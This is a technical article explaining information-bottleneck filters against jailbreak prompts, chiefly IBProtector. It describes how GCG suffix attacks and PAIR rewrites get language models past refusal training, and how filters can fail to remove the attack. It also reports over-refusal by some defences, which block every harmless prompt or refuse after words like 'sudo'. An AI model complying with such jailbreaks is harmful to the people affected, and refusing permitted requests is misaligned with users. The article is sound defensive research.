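# Filtering adversarial prompts with the information bottleneck: deleting uninformative tokens before a language model reads them

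## Jailbreak prompts, tokens and the basic measures of information

Information-bottleneck filtering defends large language models against prompts designed to get round their safety training. A small program reads each prompt first, keeps the parts that bear on how the model ought to respond, and deletes or overwrites the rest. The method is based on the information-bottleneck principle, a rule in information theory for compressing data while keeping whatever helps to predict a chosen quantity. The main example is IBProtector, a trainable filter that Liu, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Protecting Your LLMs with Information Bottleneck* (2024).

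### Tokens, refusals and jailbreak prompts

Before a language model processes a prompt, software called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or symbols, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. These numbers are only labels. Liu and colleagues give the example of token number 21, where multiplying the number by 0.3 gives a value that doesn't correspond to any token. A filter can therefore keep or replace a token, but it can't pass a fraction of one to the model.

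From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Jin, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakZoo*, a survey of attacks and defences, write the probability of a whole response $y$, made of $m$ tokens, to a prompt of $n$ tokens as a product:

$$p(y \mid x_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(x_{n+i} \mid x_{1:n+i-1})$$

Every factor depends on the entire prompt, so a token anywhere in it can change the probabilities of the first words of the response, and through them the rest of the response. Attackers exploit this by adding tokens, and a filter tries to exploit it by deleting tokens.

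A model trained only to continue text would continue a request for bomb instructions about as readily as a request for a recipe, so developers train it further. They can collect prompts with the responses they want, including refusals, and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people score the model's responses, a second model learns to predict the scores, and developers tune the language model towards responses with high predicted scores. After such training, a question about how to make a bomb gets a reply like "Sorry, I can't help with that." Both methods make refusal more probable after such prompts but don't add a rule that guarantees it, so rewording a prompt can still make the model comply.

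A jailbreak prompt is a prompt written or optimised to make a model answer a request it is trained to refuse. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define success formally in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark. The attacker transforms a harmful request $P_{\text{harm}}$ into a jailbreak prompt $P_j$, and the model $M$ returns a response $R = M(P_j)$. The jailbreak succeeds if a human or automatic judge finds that $R$ fulfils the intent of $P_{\text{harm}}$. The judge looks at the original request because the transformation may have changed the wording beyond recognition.

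A jailbreak prompt combines a request with the attacker's changes to it, and how easily the two can be separated depends on the attack. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient, 2023), the standard token-level attack, uses a model's internals to search for a string of tokens to append to the request. This string, called the adversarial suffix, usually looks like gibberish, and the request before it is unchanged. PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement, 2023), the standard prompt-level attack, uses a second language model to rewrite the request in fluent language, and needs to see only the target model's responses. The rewrite may reword the request and place it inside a story or a professional pretext, and the resulting prompt can contain nothing that looks odd.

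The threat from either attack varies widely between models. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried both on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, with 50 harmful instructions and no added defence. GCG succeeded on none of them and PAIR on 22%. In the benchmark by Xu and colleagues, PAIR succeeded 14% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 80% of the time against Qwen3-235B, although both models date from 2025. Results for a filter mean little without the attack's success rate on the undefended model, because the attack may already fail there without the filter.

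### Where an input filter sits

An input filter edits or blocks a prompt before it reaches the target model, the model the filter protects. Xu and colleagues sort defences by whether they act on the input, in the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), in the model's parameters through fine-tuning, during generation, or on the finished output.

Retraining puts the defence inside the model, where it adds almost no overhead per query, but it requires access to the parameters and must be repeated for every model. Output checking leaves the model unchanged and has the great advantage of inspecting an actual response. However, it happens only after the model has responded, and Mia and colleagues point out that if the model can use tools, a check on the final response cannot reverse an action the model has already taken.

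A defender can use an input filter with a model they can access only through an API, and can move the filter from one model to another. But the filter runs before the model responds, so it has to predict the response. It also protects only the input it is applied to. A filter on the user's first message will miss hostile text that arrives later in a retrieved document or a tool's output.

Some input filters decide whether a prompt is harmful and block it if it is. The editing filters discussed here change the prompt and leave that decision to the target model. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the primary defence rests on the target model. If that model had no refusal training, even a perfect editing filter would only give it a cleaner version of the harmful request.

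### Entropy

To keep the informative tokens and drop the others, a filter needs a number for "informative". The usual starting point is entropy, which Shannon introduced in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) as a measure of uncertainty. For a variable $X$ that takes the value $x$ with probability $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) illustrates it with coins. One flip of a fair coin gives 1 bit, and three flips give 3. A flip of a biased coin gives less than 1 bit, and a flip of a two-headed coin gives 0 because the outcome is certain. For a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the formula gives about 0.47 bits. Machine-learning papers often use natural logarithms, which make the unit the nat; 1 bit is about 0.69 nats.

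Shannon also applied the measure to English and estimated its redundancy at roughly 50%, counting only patterns up to about eight letters long. One of his methods was to delete letters from a text and ask someone to restore them. If the person can still do it with half the letters gone, the redundancy must exceed 50%. This gives some support to the idea of deleting parts of a prompt, but his readers could restore only what they could predict, and a predictable word may still be important.

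In Shannon's sense, random gibberish is as informative as text can be. Shannon printed a sample made by drawing letters and spaces with equal probability, which begins "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". Each symbol in it carries $\log_2 27 \approx 4.75$ bits, the most that 27 symbols allow. Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, warns that a message full of meaning and a message of pure nonsense can carry exactly the same amount of information. A GCG suffix resembles Shannon's random letters far more than English, so a filter that kept the tokens with the most information of this kind might keep the attack and delete the request.

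### Mutual information

What the filter needs is information *about* something, namely the right response. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X), \qquad H(Y\mid X) = -\sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\log_2 p(y\mid x)$$

The term $H(Y\mid X)$, the conditional entropy, is the uncertainty about $Y$ that remains on average once $X$ is known.

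Suppose a service should refuse half the messages it receives and answer the other half. Let $Y$ be the right response, so that $H(Y)$ is 1 bit, and let $X$ record whether the message contains the word "please". If the word is equally common in both groups, knowing $X$ leaves the full bit of uncertainty, and the mutual information is zero. If $X$ instead records a word that appears in 90% of the messages that should be refused and 10% of the others, knowing $X$ leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, as with the biased coin, and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

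Chodrow (2017), in the introductory text *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, proves that mutual information is never negative and is zero only when the two variables are independent. Unlike a correlation coefficient, it detects every kind of statistical dependence. But it is hard to use because computing it requires a good estimate of the variables' joint distribution, which Chodrow notes is seldom available. Nobody can tabulate how often each possible prompt of several hundred tokens occurs with each possible response, so a practical filter has to use a substitute or a bound.

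Mutual information cannot always be split into separate contributions from each token. If two fair coins are flipped and $Y$ is whether they match, each coin alone gives no information about $Y$, but the pair gives one bit. Words often interact in a similar way. The meaning of "kill", for example, depends on whether "a frozen Python process" or "my neighbour" follows it. A score that takes tokens one at a time can therefore underrate both parts of such a phrase.

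### Kullback-Leibler divergence

The third measure compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes. The Kullback-Leibler divergence of $q$ from $p$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. One can read it as the average extra surprise per observation, beyond the unavoidable amount, for someone who believes $q$ when the truth is $p$. If a gambler thinks a coin is fair but it lands heads 90% of the time, the divergence is about 0.53 bits. If the gambler thinks it lands heads 90% of the time but it is fair, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. Because the order of the distributions matters, the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense.

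Small divergences add up quickly. Chodrow imagines a player drawing from a very large deck with the black cards removed, who expects all four suits in equal numbers. The divergence is 1 bit per card. After 100 draws, the player would have assigned a probability of around $10^{-30}$ to a result like the one observed.

The divergence in the coin example equals the mutual information of the telltale word, 0.53 bits, because mutual information is the average divergence of one's beliefs about $Y$ after seeing $X$ from one's beliefs before. Checking for the word moves the probability of a refusal from 50% to either 90% or 10%, which is the same gap as between the two coins. A filter can also use the divergence more directly, to measure how far an edit to the prompt shifts the target model's probabilities for the next token.

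### Two rates for judging a filter

Attack success rate is the share of attack prompts that a study's judging rule counts as answered harmfully. With $N$ attempts, and $S_k$ equal to 1 if attempt $k$ succeeds and 0 if it fails,

$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S_k$$

Benign answering rate is the share of harmless prompts that receive an answer and not a refusal:

$$\text{benign answering rate} = \frac{\text{harmless prompts answered}}{\text{harmless prompts tried}}$$

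A defence needs both, because refusing everything brings the attack success rate to zero. Mia and colleagues tested 16 defences on two models, with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones. Two of the defences, Prompt Guard and Robust Aligned, blocked every harmful prompt on both models but also refused all 250 harmless ones.

The attack success rate depends on the judge, so figures from studies with different judging rules are not strictly comparable. It also varies by chance. Xu and colleagues found PAIR among the least stable of 13 attacks, with prompts made for the same question often succeeding in one case and failing in the next. The benign answering rate counts a poor answer as an answer, which is a serious gap when the defence alters the user's words. In tests by Mia and colleagues on Qwen3.5-4B, a defence that paraphrases the prompt raised refusals of harmless prompts from 2.4%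 to 18.8%, while the score for response quality fell from 67% to 29%. The extra refusals are too few to explain a drop of that size, so the answers the model did give were also much worse.

### The hypothesis

The intuition behind filtering is that the harmful request carries most of a jailbreak prompt's meaning and the text wrapped around it carries little. If that text is removed, a model that would have refused the bare request should recognise it and refuse again. Liu and colleagues describe a similar aim. They want to highlight the tokens likely to be unsafe, so that the target model can recognise them itself, and to preserve enough of a safe prompt for a normal reply. This is a hypothesis about how models behave, and "carries little" has to mean little mutual information with the expected response, which is a refusal for a harmful request and an answer for a harmless one. It cannot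 mean low entropy, because any gibberish suffix has high entropy.

Chodrow proves the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a variable cannot increase the information it holds about another. A filtered prompt therefore cannot contain more information about the right response than the original did. If filtering helps, the original already contained enough information to justify a refusal, but the model did not refuse, presumably because the wrapping changed its next-token probabilities. Only experiments can show whether removing the wrapping reverses that change.

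GCG prompts are easier to filter because the request is in plain words, with the junk text attached at one end. PAIR prompts may have no clear boundary between the framing and the request, since both share the same sentences. Framing also sometimes changes what the right response is. For example, a question about lethal doses reads differently when the prompt places it in a poison-control clinic. A filter that deletes this context could make a harmless prompt look harmful.

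A model may decline a heavily cut prompt because it cannot understand it, so a fall in attack success would not show that the model had recognized the danger. To distinguish the two explanations, an experimenter has to read the refusals, or shorten harmless prompts by the same amount and check whether the model still answers them.

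## The information-bottleneck principle and which tokens it says to keep

A filter that can measure how much each part of a prompt bears on the right response still needs a rule for how much to cut, and the information bottleneck supplies one. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed it in *The information bottleneck method* (1999) to fix a weakness in the theory of lossy compression, which works out how few bits can represent a signal within a permitted amount of distortion. To apply that theory, one must first choose a measure of distortion, and that choice determines which features of the signal count. Nobody knows the correct measure for speech. The information bottleneck instead uses a second variable, called the relevant variable, and keeps whatever in the signal helps to predict it. When compressing a speech recording, for example, the words must be preserved if the relevant variable is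 the transcript, but they can be lost if it is the speaker's identity, as long as the voice is preserved.

### The objective

Let $X$ be the prompt, $Y$ the relevant variable and $X_{\text{sub}}$ the compressed prompt. In the form that Liu and colleagues use, the objective is

$$\min_{p(x_{\text{sub}}\mid x)} \; \alpha\, I(X;X_{\text{sub}}) - I(Y;X_{\text{sub}})$$

The minimum is over all rules, including random ones, for turning a prompt into a compressed version. The first term penalizes each bit of information the compressed version retains about the original prompt, and the second rewards each bit it retains about $Y$. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much information about $Y$ an extra bit about the prompt must add to be worth retaining. At $\alpha = 0.5$, it must add more than half a bit. Tishby and colleagues put their weight, $\beta$, on the other term, so $\alpha$ here equals $1/\beta$.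 When $\alpha$ is very large, the best rule maps every prompt to the same output, and as $\alpha$ approaches zero, it retains increasingly fine detail.

Tishby and colleagues also derived the form of the best rule:

$$p(x_{\text{sub}}\mid x) \propto p(x_{\text{sub}})\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[p(y\mid x)\,\|\,p(y\mid x_{\text{sub}})\big]\right)$$

A prompt is likely to be mapped to a compressed version that implies nearly the same probabilities for $Y$. Two prompts that call for the same response therefore get the same treatment, even if their wording is very different. The derivation yields the Kullback-Leibler divergence as the distortion measure, so no one has to choose one. The right-hand side of the formula depends on the rule it defines, so solving it takes repeated approximation. The formula also assumes that the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$ is known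 and that the rule can produce any output. A prompt filter, however, has only a sample of prompts and can only keep or replace whole tokens.

### Sufficient and minimal

Liu and colleagues describe a good compressed prompt as minimal and sufficient. Achille and Soatto (2017) define both terms exactly in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*. A compressed version is sufficient if $I(Y;X_{\text{sub}}) = I(Y;X)$, meaning that compression has lost no information about $Y$. It is minimal if no other sufficient version has a smaller $I(X;X_{\text{sub}})$. An uncut prompt is always sufficient. An empty prompt is as compact as possible, but it is sufficient only if the original prompt held no information about $Y$. *JailMeter* (2026) uses the same terms but applies the principle to a model's response, cutting it down to the evidence that the model answered a malicious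 question.

Achille and Soatto use these definitions to explain why compression should remove distractions. They call a variable $N$ a nuisance if it affects the input but is independent of $Y$, so that $I(Y;N) = 0$. For any sufficient $X_{\text{sub}}$ they prove that

$$I(X_{\text{sub}};N) \le I(X;X_{\text{sub}}) - I(X;Y)$$

The right-hand side is the number of bits retained beyond those needed to predict $Y$. If a rule reduces this excess to zero, the output contains no information about any nuisance, including those nobody anticipated. This is the best theoretical argument for bottleneck filtering, because a filter then needs no list of known attacks. However, the argument assumes that the attack text is independent of $Y$ and that the filter can bring the excess near zero. A filter that must keep or drop whole tokens may be unable to do so.

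### An example with three bits

Suppose three independent fair coin flips describe each prompt. $R$ is 1 if the prompt contains a harmful request, $S$ is 1 if it contains an adversarial suffix, and $F$ is 1 if it contains some filler, such as a greeting. The filter chooses which of the three to pass on and makes the same choice for every prompt. Let $Y$ be the correct decision, which is to refuse exactly when $R = 1$. Then $R$ carries one bit of information about $Y$, and $S$ and $F$ carry none. The scores at $\alpha = 0.5$ are as follows, where lower is better.

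| Kept | Bits of the prompt kept | Bits about the correct decision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $R$ | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| $S$ or $F$ alone | 1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| $R$ with one other | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $S$ and $F$ | 2 | 0 | +1 |
| Everything | 3 | 1 | +0.5 |

Keeping $R$ alone is best. It is sufficient because it determines the decision, and minimal because nothing smaller does. The suffix, like the greeting, should be deleted because it adds a bit of information without helping to determine the decision.

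Now let the relevant variable $Y$ be what an undefended model actually does, with everything else unchanged. Suppose the model refuses only when $R = 1$ and $S = 0$, so the suffix always prevents a refusal. The model refuses a quarter of all prompts, so the entropy of its output is 0.811 bits. It always answers if $R = 0$ and refuses half the time if $R = 1$, so knowing $R$ leaves half a bit of uncertainty on average. $R$ therefore carries 0.311 bits about the output, and by the same arithmetic so does $S$. Together they carry the full 0.811 bits, more than the sum of the two separate amounts.

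At $\alpha = 0.25$, keeping both $R$ and $S$ gives the best score, −0.311, compared with −0.061 for keeping $R$ alone. The best filter therefore passes the request with its suffix attached, and the attack succeeds. The suffix is informative about this model's behaviour because it changes that behaviour. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the best choice is to delete everything. The optimum switches from keeping both bits to keeping neither at $\alpha \approx 0.406$, and no weight makes it best to keep the request and drop the suffix.

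Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by defining $Y$ as the expected response rather than the actual one. Methods that rate tokens by how strongly the tokens affect an undefended model's output are at greater risk, because a successful suffix will rate highly.

### When the training data make the suffix informative

Choosing the correct decision as $Y$ removed the suffix in the table only because suffixes were equally common in harmful and harmless prompts. A filter's training data may not have this balance. Liu and colleagues trained IBProtector on 400 GCG prompts, 400 PAIR prompts and 400 ordinary trivia questions from TriviaQA. Every GCG suffix in that data accompanies a harmful request.

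Suppose the expected response is "refuse" for the 800 attacks and "answer" for the 400 trivia questions. The entropy of the decision is then 0.918 bits. Every prompt with a suffix should be refused, while prompts without one divide evenly between refusals and answers. Knowing whether a suffix is present reduces the entropy to 0.667 bits. The suffix therefore carries about 0.25 bits about the correct decision, so in this dataset it isn't a nuisance in Achille and Soatto's sense.

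A filter that could read $R$ directly would still have no use for the suffix. But no token states whether the request is harmful, and the request's words are imperfect evidence. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every harmful training prompt has a suffix and no harmless one does, while a word from the request matches the correct decision only 90% of the time. At $\alpha = 0.5$, keeping the word alone scores −0.03, keeping both scores −0.27 and keeping the suffix alone scores −0.5. Lower scores are better, so the objective favours deleting the request and keeping the suffix.

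IBProtector is partly protected against this, because its training loss measures how the target model responds to the masked prompt, and a GCG suffix does little to make that model refuse. Even so, in an example from Liu and colleagues, the filter replaces much of a suffix with full stops but keeps fragments of it, including the words "rule" and "separately", though one example can't show why.

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, studied the same weakness in methods that pick out the words explaining a classifier's prediction. One of their examples is a beer review with a high score for smell. The sentence about smell is the right explanation, but beers that smell good tend to taste good, so the sentence about taste predicts the smell score too. They also built a small model with binary variables, in which $Y$ has a cause, an effect and a third variable not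 directly connected to it, and each matches $Y$ 90% of the time. Each therefore carries the same 0.53 bits of information about $Y$, so selecting by mutual information does not favor the cause.

A change of circumstances does separate the cause from the effect. When Chang and colleagues raised the probability that the cause equals 1 from 0.5 to 0.6, the cause still matched $Y$ 90% of the time whichever value it took, but the effect now matched 92.6% of the time when it was 1 and 86.7% when it was 0. They therefore train on several environments and keep only words whose relation to $Y$ stays the same in all of them. For a prompt filter, this could mean attaching suffixes to harmless training questions as well, so that a suffix stops predicting refusal.

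There is evidence that defences learn such shortcuts. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) examined models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a user's query or in retrieved text. When they put two harmless exam questions in one prompt, a Llama 3 model trained with one such defence, StruQ, refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90%. Without the defence, the rates were 0.5% and 4%. Inserting a single word common in attacks, such as "sudo" or "override", raised false refusals by up to 50%, but technical terms of similar length did not have this effect.

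*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) gives a plausible reason for the effect of position: injected instructions usually arrive in a tool's output, near the end of the input, so the model learns to treat whatever comes last as suspicious. These defences retrain the model rather than edit prompts, so the percentages don't apply to IBProtector. But its data has the same kind of imbalance, because the attack text appears only in examples labelled "attack". Whether a token is uninformative depends on the relevant variable and on the prompts used to estimate the information, so the same suffix can be informative in one setup and uninformative in another.

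### What deletion can improve

By the data processing inequality, deleting tokens cannot add information. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) prove that preprocessing also cannot reduce the error rate of a binary classifier that already makes the best possible use of its input. Deletion can therefore help only a model that uses its input less than optimally.

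The undefended model in the three-bit example is such a model. It wrongly answers whenever $R = 1$ and $S = 1$, a quarter of all prompts. If a filter removes every suffix, the model makes no mistakes. The prompt contains one bit about the correct decision both before and after filtering, but the model's output goes from carrying 0.311 bits about that decision to carrying the full bit. This difference between the information present and the information a given model can use matters for some of the scores that rank tokens.

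Turgeman and Tirer show that even a very good classifier can benefit from reducing the number of dimensions in its input. In their setting, the data form two clouds of points in $d$ dimensions, one for each class. The classifier estimates the centre of each cloud from $N$ examples, then assigns a new point to the nearer centre. This would be optimal with unlimited examples, but they prove that for any finite number, projecting the data onto fewer dimensions while preserving the distance between the centres lowers the (approximate) error rate.

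With 1,000 dimensions, ten examples per class and class centres four standard deviations apart, their formula gives a classifier error rate of about 30% on the raw data and about 10% after a projection to 100 dimensions. The best possible error rate is 2.3%. The projection adds no information, but it reduces the error by removing directions in which the classifier was fitting noise.

A language model facing a jailbreak is in a different position because its training is over and the attacker has chosen an input unlike those it learned from. Turgeman and Tirer don't analyze this case because they consider it obvious that processing should help when it brings inputs closer to the training data. But a filter may not bring them closer. Removing a suffix moves a prompt back towards the plain requests that the model learned to refuse, but replacing scattered words with full stops creates another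 kind of unfamiliar text, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Why adjusting alpha may change little

The weight $\alpha$ looks like a dial that a developer could turn gradually from light filtering to heavy filtering. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios*, show that it doesn't work like that when $Y$ is a deterministic function of $X$, meaning that each input has exactly one correct output. Their argument takes one line:

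$$\alpha I(X;X_{\text{sub}}) - I(Y;X_{\text{sub}}) \;\ge\; -(1-\alpha)\,I(Y;X_{\text{sub}}) \;\ge\; -(1-\alpha)\,H(Y)$$

The first step uses the data processing inequality, which implies that $X_{\text{sub}}$ cannot contain more information about $Y$ than about $X$. The second holds for $\alpha$ up to 1, because information about $Y$ cannot exceed $Y$'s entropy. An output that copies $Y$ reaches the bound exactly, so the same solution is optimal for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Above 1, the best choice is to keep nothing.

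This can also be shown as a curve of the most information about $Y$ obtainable for each number of bits kept. In the deterministic case, the curve rises in a straight line until it reaches $H(Y)$ and then stays flat. Changing $\alpha$ changes the slope of a line that touches the curve from above. For every slope between 0 and 1, the line touches the curve at its corner, whereas on a smoothly bending curve the point of contact would move as the slope changed.

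Kolchinsky and colleagues saw this behaviour in a neural network trained on images of handwritten digits. Across the whole range of weights, they found three solutions on the curve: no compression, the corner and total collapse. The collapse happened at a weight of about 0.45 instead of the theoretical value of 1. They attributed this difference to practical details of the optimisation.

Prompt filters are close to the deterministic case. If each training prompt has one expected response, as in IBProtector's training set, then $Y$ is a function of $X$ in that data. Small departures from determinism don't help much, since Kolchinsky and colleagues prove that the optimal solutions then lie close to the same corner.

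Their theorem allows any output, including a copy of the right answer, which a token filter normally can't produce. Suppose the correct decision is to refuse only if a prompt contains both "kill" and "neighbour", and each word appears independently in half of all prompts. The decision has an entropy of 0.811 bits, but a filter has to keep two bits to convey it. As in the earlier example with the same arithmetic, the best filter keeps both words when $\alpha$ is below 0.406 and neither when it is above. So $\alpha$ does affect what a token filter keeps, but the change can be abrupt rather than gradual.

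A developer tuning $\alpha$ can therefore expect stretches where changing it does nothing, followed by a sudden loss of the content that the decision depends on. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues report that when the compression term dominated, the masked prompt no longer predicted the expected response and the benign answering rate fell dramatically. The thresholds in these small examples don't apply to their $\alpha$, because IBProtector minimises a substitute objective on a different scale.

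Kolchinsky and colleagues suggest penalising the square of $I(X;X_{\text{sub}})$, so that each weight gives a different solution. It's unclear whether a filter would benefit, because every solution between the corner and total collapse loses some information about the right response. One optimal way to lose it is to copy $Y$ some of the time and output a constant otherwise.

A useless filter can also score well. Suppose every prompt contains a comma, and a filter reduces each harmful prompt to its comma and each harmless one to nothing. If half the prompts are harmful, the output carries one bit of information about the prompt and fully determines the correct decision, so the filter scores −0.5 at $\alpha = 0.5$, the same as keeping $R$. But the target model would receive only a comma or nothing. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that this can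 happen when developers train a selector together with the model that reads its selections, because the selector can encode the answer in its choice of what to keep. Liu and colleagues call this problem signalling and modify their training loss to discourage it.

### Averages and attackers

Mutual information is an average over a distribution of prompts, but an attacker doesn't sample from that distribution. Suppose half of all prompts are harmful and a filter conveys the correct decision perfectly, except for one odd phrasing that makes a harmful request look harmless. If that phrasing accounts for one prompt in a thousand, the filter still conveys about 0.99 of the possible 1 bit, so fixing the error would barely improve the training objective. An attacker who finds the phrasing can use it to make every harmful request look harmless.

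Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, replace the average with a worst case. They let an attacker shift each input by up to a fixed distance and ask how little information the compressed version might then contain about its input. Call that minimum $I_{\text{worst}}$. If there are $K$ equally common labels, they prove that every classifier working from the compressed version has an error rate under attack of at least

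$$1 - \frac{I_{\text{worst}} + 1}{\log_2 K}$$

with information in bits. With ten labels and a worst case of 1 bit, the error rate is at least 40%, however much information survives on ordinary inputs. High worst-case information is thus necessary for robustness, but the theorem doesn't make it sufficient. For a choice between refusing and answering, $K$ is 2 and the bound is never above zero, so it gives no guarantee in either direction. The result also exposes a tension with the bottleneck, whose compression term pushes down the information that must stay high under attack.

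Experiments with image classifiers give a further reason for caution. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) concluded that earlier studies had overestimated how much training with a bottleneck improves the robustness of these classifiers.

Chang and colleagues prove a worst-case result in favour of selecting the right words. In their model, keeping only the cause of $Y$ minimises the loss in the most hostile environment. Environments can differ in how often the cause occurs and how the other variables relate to it, but not in how the cause relates to $Y$. The equivalent for prompts would be an attacker who may add any suffix or story but must leave the harmful request recognisable. GCG meets that condition, but PAIR may not.

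## How the principle becomes a trainable filter

Nobody can compute the two mutual-information terms for real prompts, so IBProtector minimises a substitute built from computable losses. Researchers developed most of the substitute's components before jailbreak filters existed, to train neural networks with a bottleneck and to find out which words a text classifier relies on.

### Bounds in place of mutual information

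Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, made the principle usable with neural networks by replacing the mutual-information terms with bounds. For the compression term, the obstacle is $p(x_{\text{sub}})$, the overall probability of a compressed text averaged over every possible prompt. The developer puts a distribution $Q$ of their own choosing in its place. The exact relation is

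$$I(X;X_{\text{sub}}) = \mathbb{E}_X\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{\text{sub}}\mid x)\,\|\,Q(x_{\text{sub}})\big)\Big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(x_{\text{sub}})\,\|\,Q(x_{\text{sub}})\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_X$ is the average over prompts. A divergence is never negative, so the first term alone is an upper bound on the mutual information. A bad choice of $Q$ makes the bound loose but not false.

The prediction term needs a model that predicts $Y$ from the compressed text $X_{\text{sub}}$. The model's average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigns to the correct answer, is at least the conditional entropy $H(Y\mid X_{\text{sub}})$. Since $I(Y;X_{\text{sub}}) = H(Y) - H(Y\mid X_{\text{sub}})$ and $H(Y)$ is fixed, reducing the loss raises a lower bound on $I(Y;X_{\text{sub}})$.

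In this method the compressed version is usually a short list of numbers, which a person can't read and an ordinary chatbot can't accept as a prompt, so a prompt filter needs a compressed version made of words.

### Masks over text

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, had already built a similar system to explain classifiers. One network selects words from a review, called a rationale, and another predicts the rating from those words alone. *Explainability as statistical inference* (2022) sets out the two penalties that keep rationales short and readable. The first, $\sum_t z_t$, counts the selected words, and the second, $\sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$, counts the switches between selecting and skipping, where $z_t$ is 1 for a selected word and 0 for a skipped one. A padding value fills the skipped positions. IBProtector has a counterpart for each of these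 parts.

*An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction* (Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues, 2020) combined the two lines of work. Its selector gives each sentence of a document a probability of being selected, and its compression term is the divergence of those probabilities from a fixed rate $r$. If people would highlight 10% of the text in the same documents, the developer sets $r$ to 0.1.

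This controls length very well. On each of five datasets, with target rates between 20% and 40%, the average share of sentences selected was within two percentage points of the target. A penalty on length alone, switched off below the target, often selected too few sentences, including only 4% on one dataset where the target was 20%. Reading less lowers accuracy somewhat. On a fact-checking dataset, the model that read only the selected sentences scored 84.7, against 89.5 for one that read everything.

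To filter prompts, Liu and colleagues adapted a version of the same divergence from *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (Miao, Liu and Li, 2022), which uses it to select the informative part of a graph.

### What IBProtector does to a prompt

The trainable part of IBProtector is the extractor, which gives every token a probability of being kept. It consists of TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters, and a one-layer network on top. Each training step works as follows.

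1. TinyLlama reads the prompt, up to a maximum of 400 tokens, and produces a vector for each token. The small network turns each vector into a keep-probability $\pi_t$ between 0 and 1.
2. For each token the program draws a 1 with probability $\pi_t$ and otherwise a 0. These draws form the mask $M$.
3. The program leaves the tokens marked 1 alone and replaces those marked 0 with a full stop.
4. The target model, LLaMA-2 7B or Vicuna 13B, processes the filtered prompt followed by the expected response, and then the original prompt followed by the same response. Each time, it gives a probability for every token of the response.
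5. The program computes the loss from these probabilities and the $\pi_t$, and adjusts the extractor to reduce it. The target model's parameters stay frozen.

The training set is the 1,200 prompts already described, each paired with an expected response. Training makes three passes over them and takes 15 to 25 minutes. It typically updates only the one-layer network and the last layer of TinyLlama.

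In use, the filter runs the first three steps and passes the result to the target model. The algorithm, as Liu and colleagues write it, still draws the mask at random, so the same prompt can be filtered differently from one run to the next. Paranjape and colleagues avoid this by always taking the highest-scoring sentences.

TinyLlama reads from left to right, so $\pi_t$ depends only on token $t$ and the tokens before it. In a GCG prompt the request comes first, so the suffix does not affect the request's keep-probabilities. In a PAIR prompt that opens with a story, the extractor scores the story before it reads the request.

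The draws are also independent, which leaves gaps in the middle of words. In one prompt addressed to "a skilled hacker", the filter left only "cker" from "hacker", after a row of full stops. Liu and colleagues tried making each draw depend on the previous five. That version answered more harmless questions but stopped fewer attacks, and inference took about 21% longer, so they kept the independent draws.

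### Why the filter replaces tokens and doesn't delete them

Training the extractor by gradient descent requires estimating how the loss would change if $\pi_t$ changed slightly. A slight change in $\pi_t$ usually doesn't change the drawn mask or the loss, so the true gradient of the drawing step is zero. Lei and colleagues used a reinforcement-learning method that tries random masks and makes the successful ones more likely, but Paranjape and colleagues found this method very unstable.

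IBProtector uses a straight-through estimator, which computes the loss with the real zeros and ones but substitutes a smooth function for the random draw when working backwards to find the gradient. The resulting gradient is wrong in principle, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the technique lacks a robust theoretical basis, though it has worked in many fields.

Replacement gives this gradient somewhere to go. The target model represents each token as a vector called an embedding. Write $e(x_t)$ for the original token's embedding and $e(\mu)$ for that of the full stop. During training the target model receives, at position $t$,

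$$\tilde{x}_t = M_t\, e(x_t) + (1-M_t)\, e(\mu)$$

and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial M_t} = \nabla_{\tilde{x}_t}\mathcal{L} \cdot \big(e(x_t) - e(\mu)\big)$$

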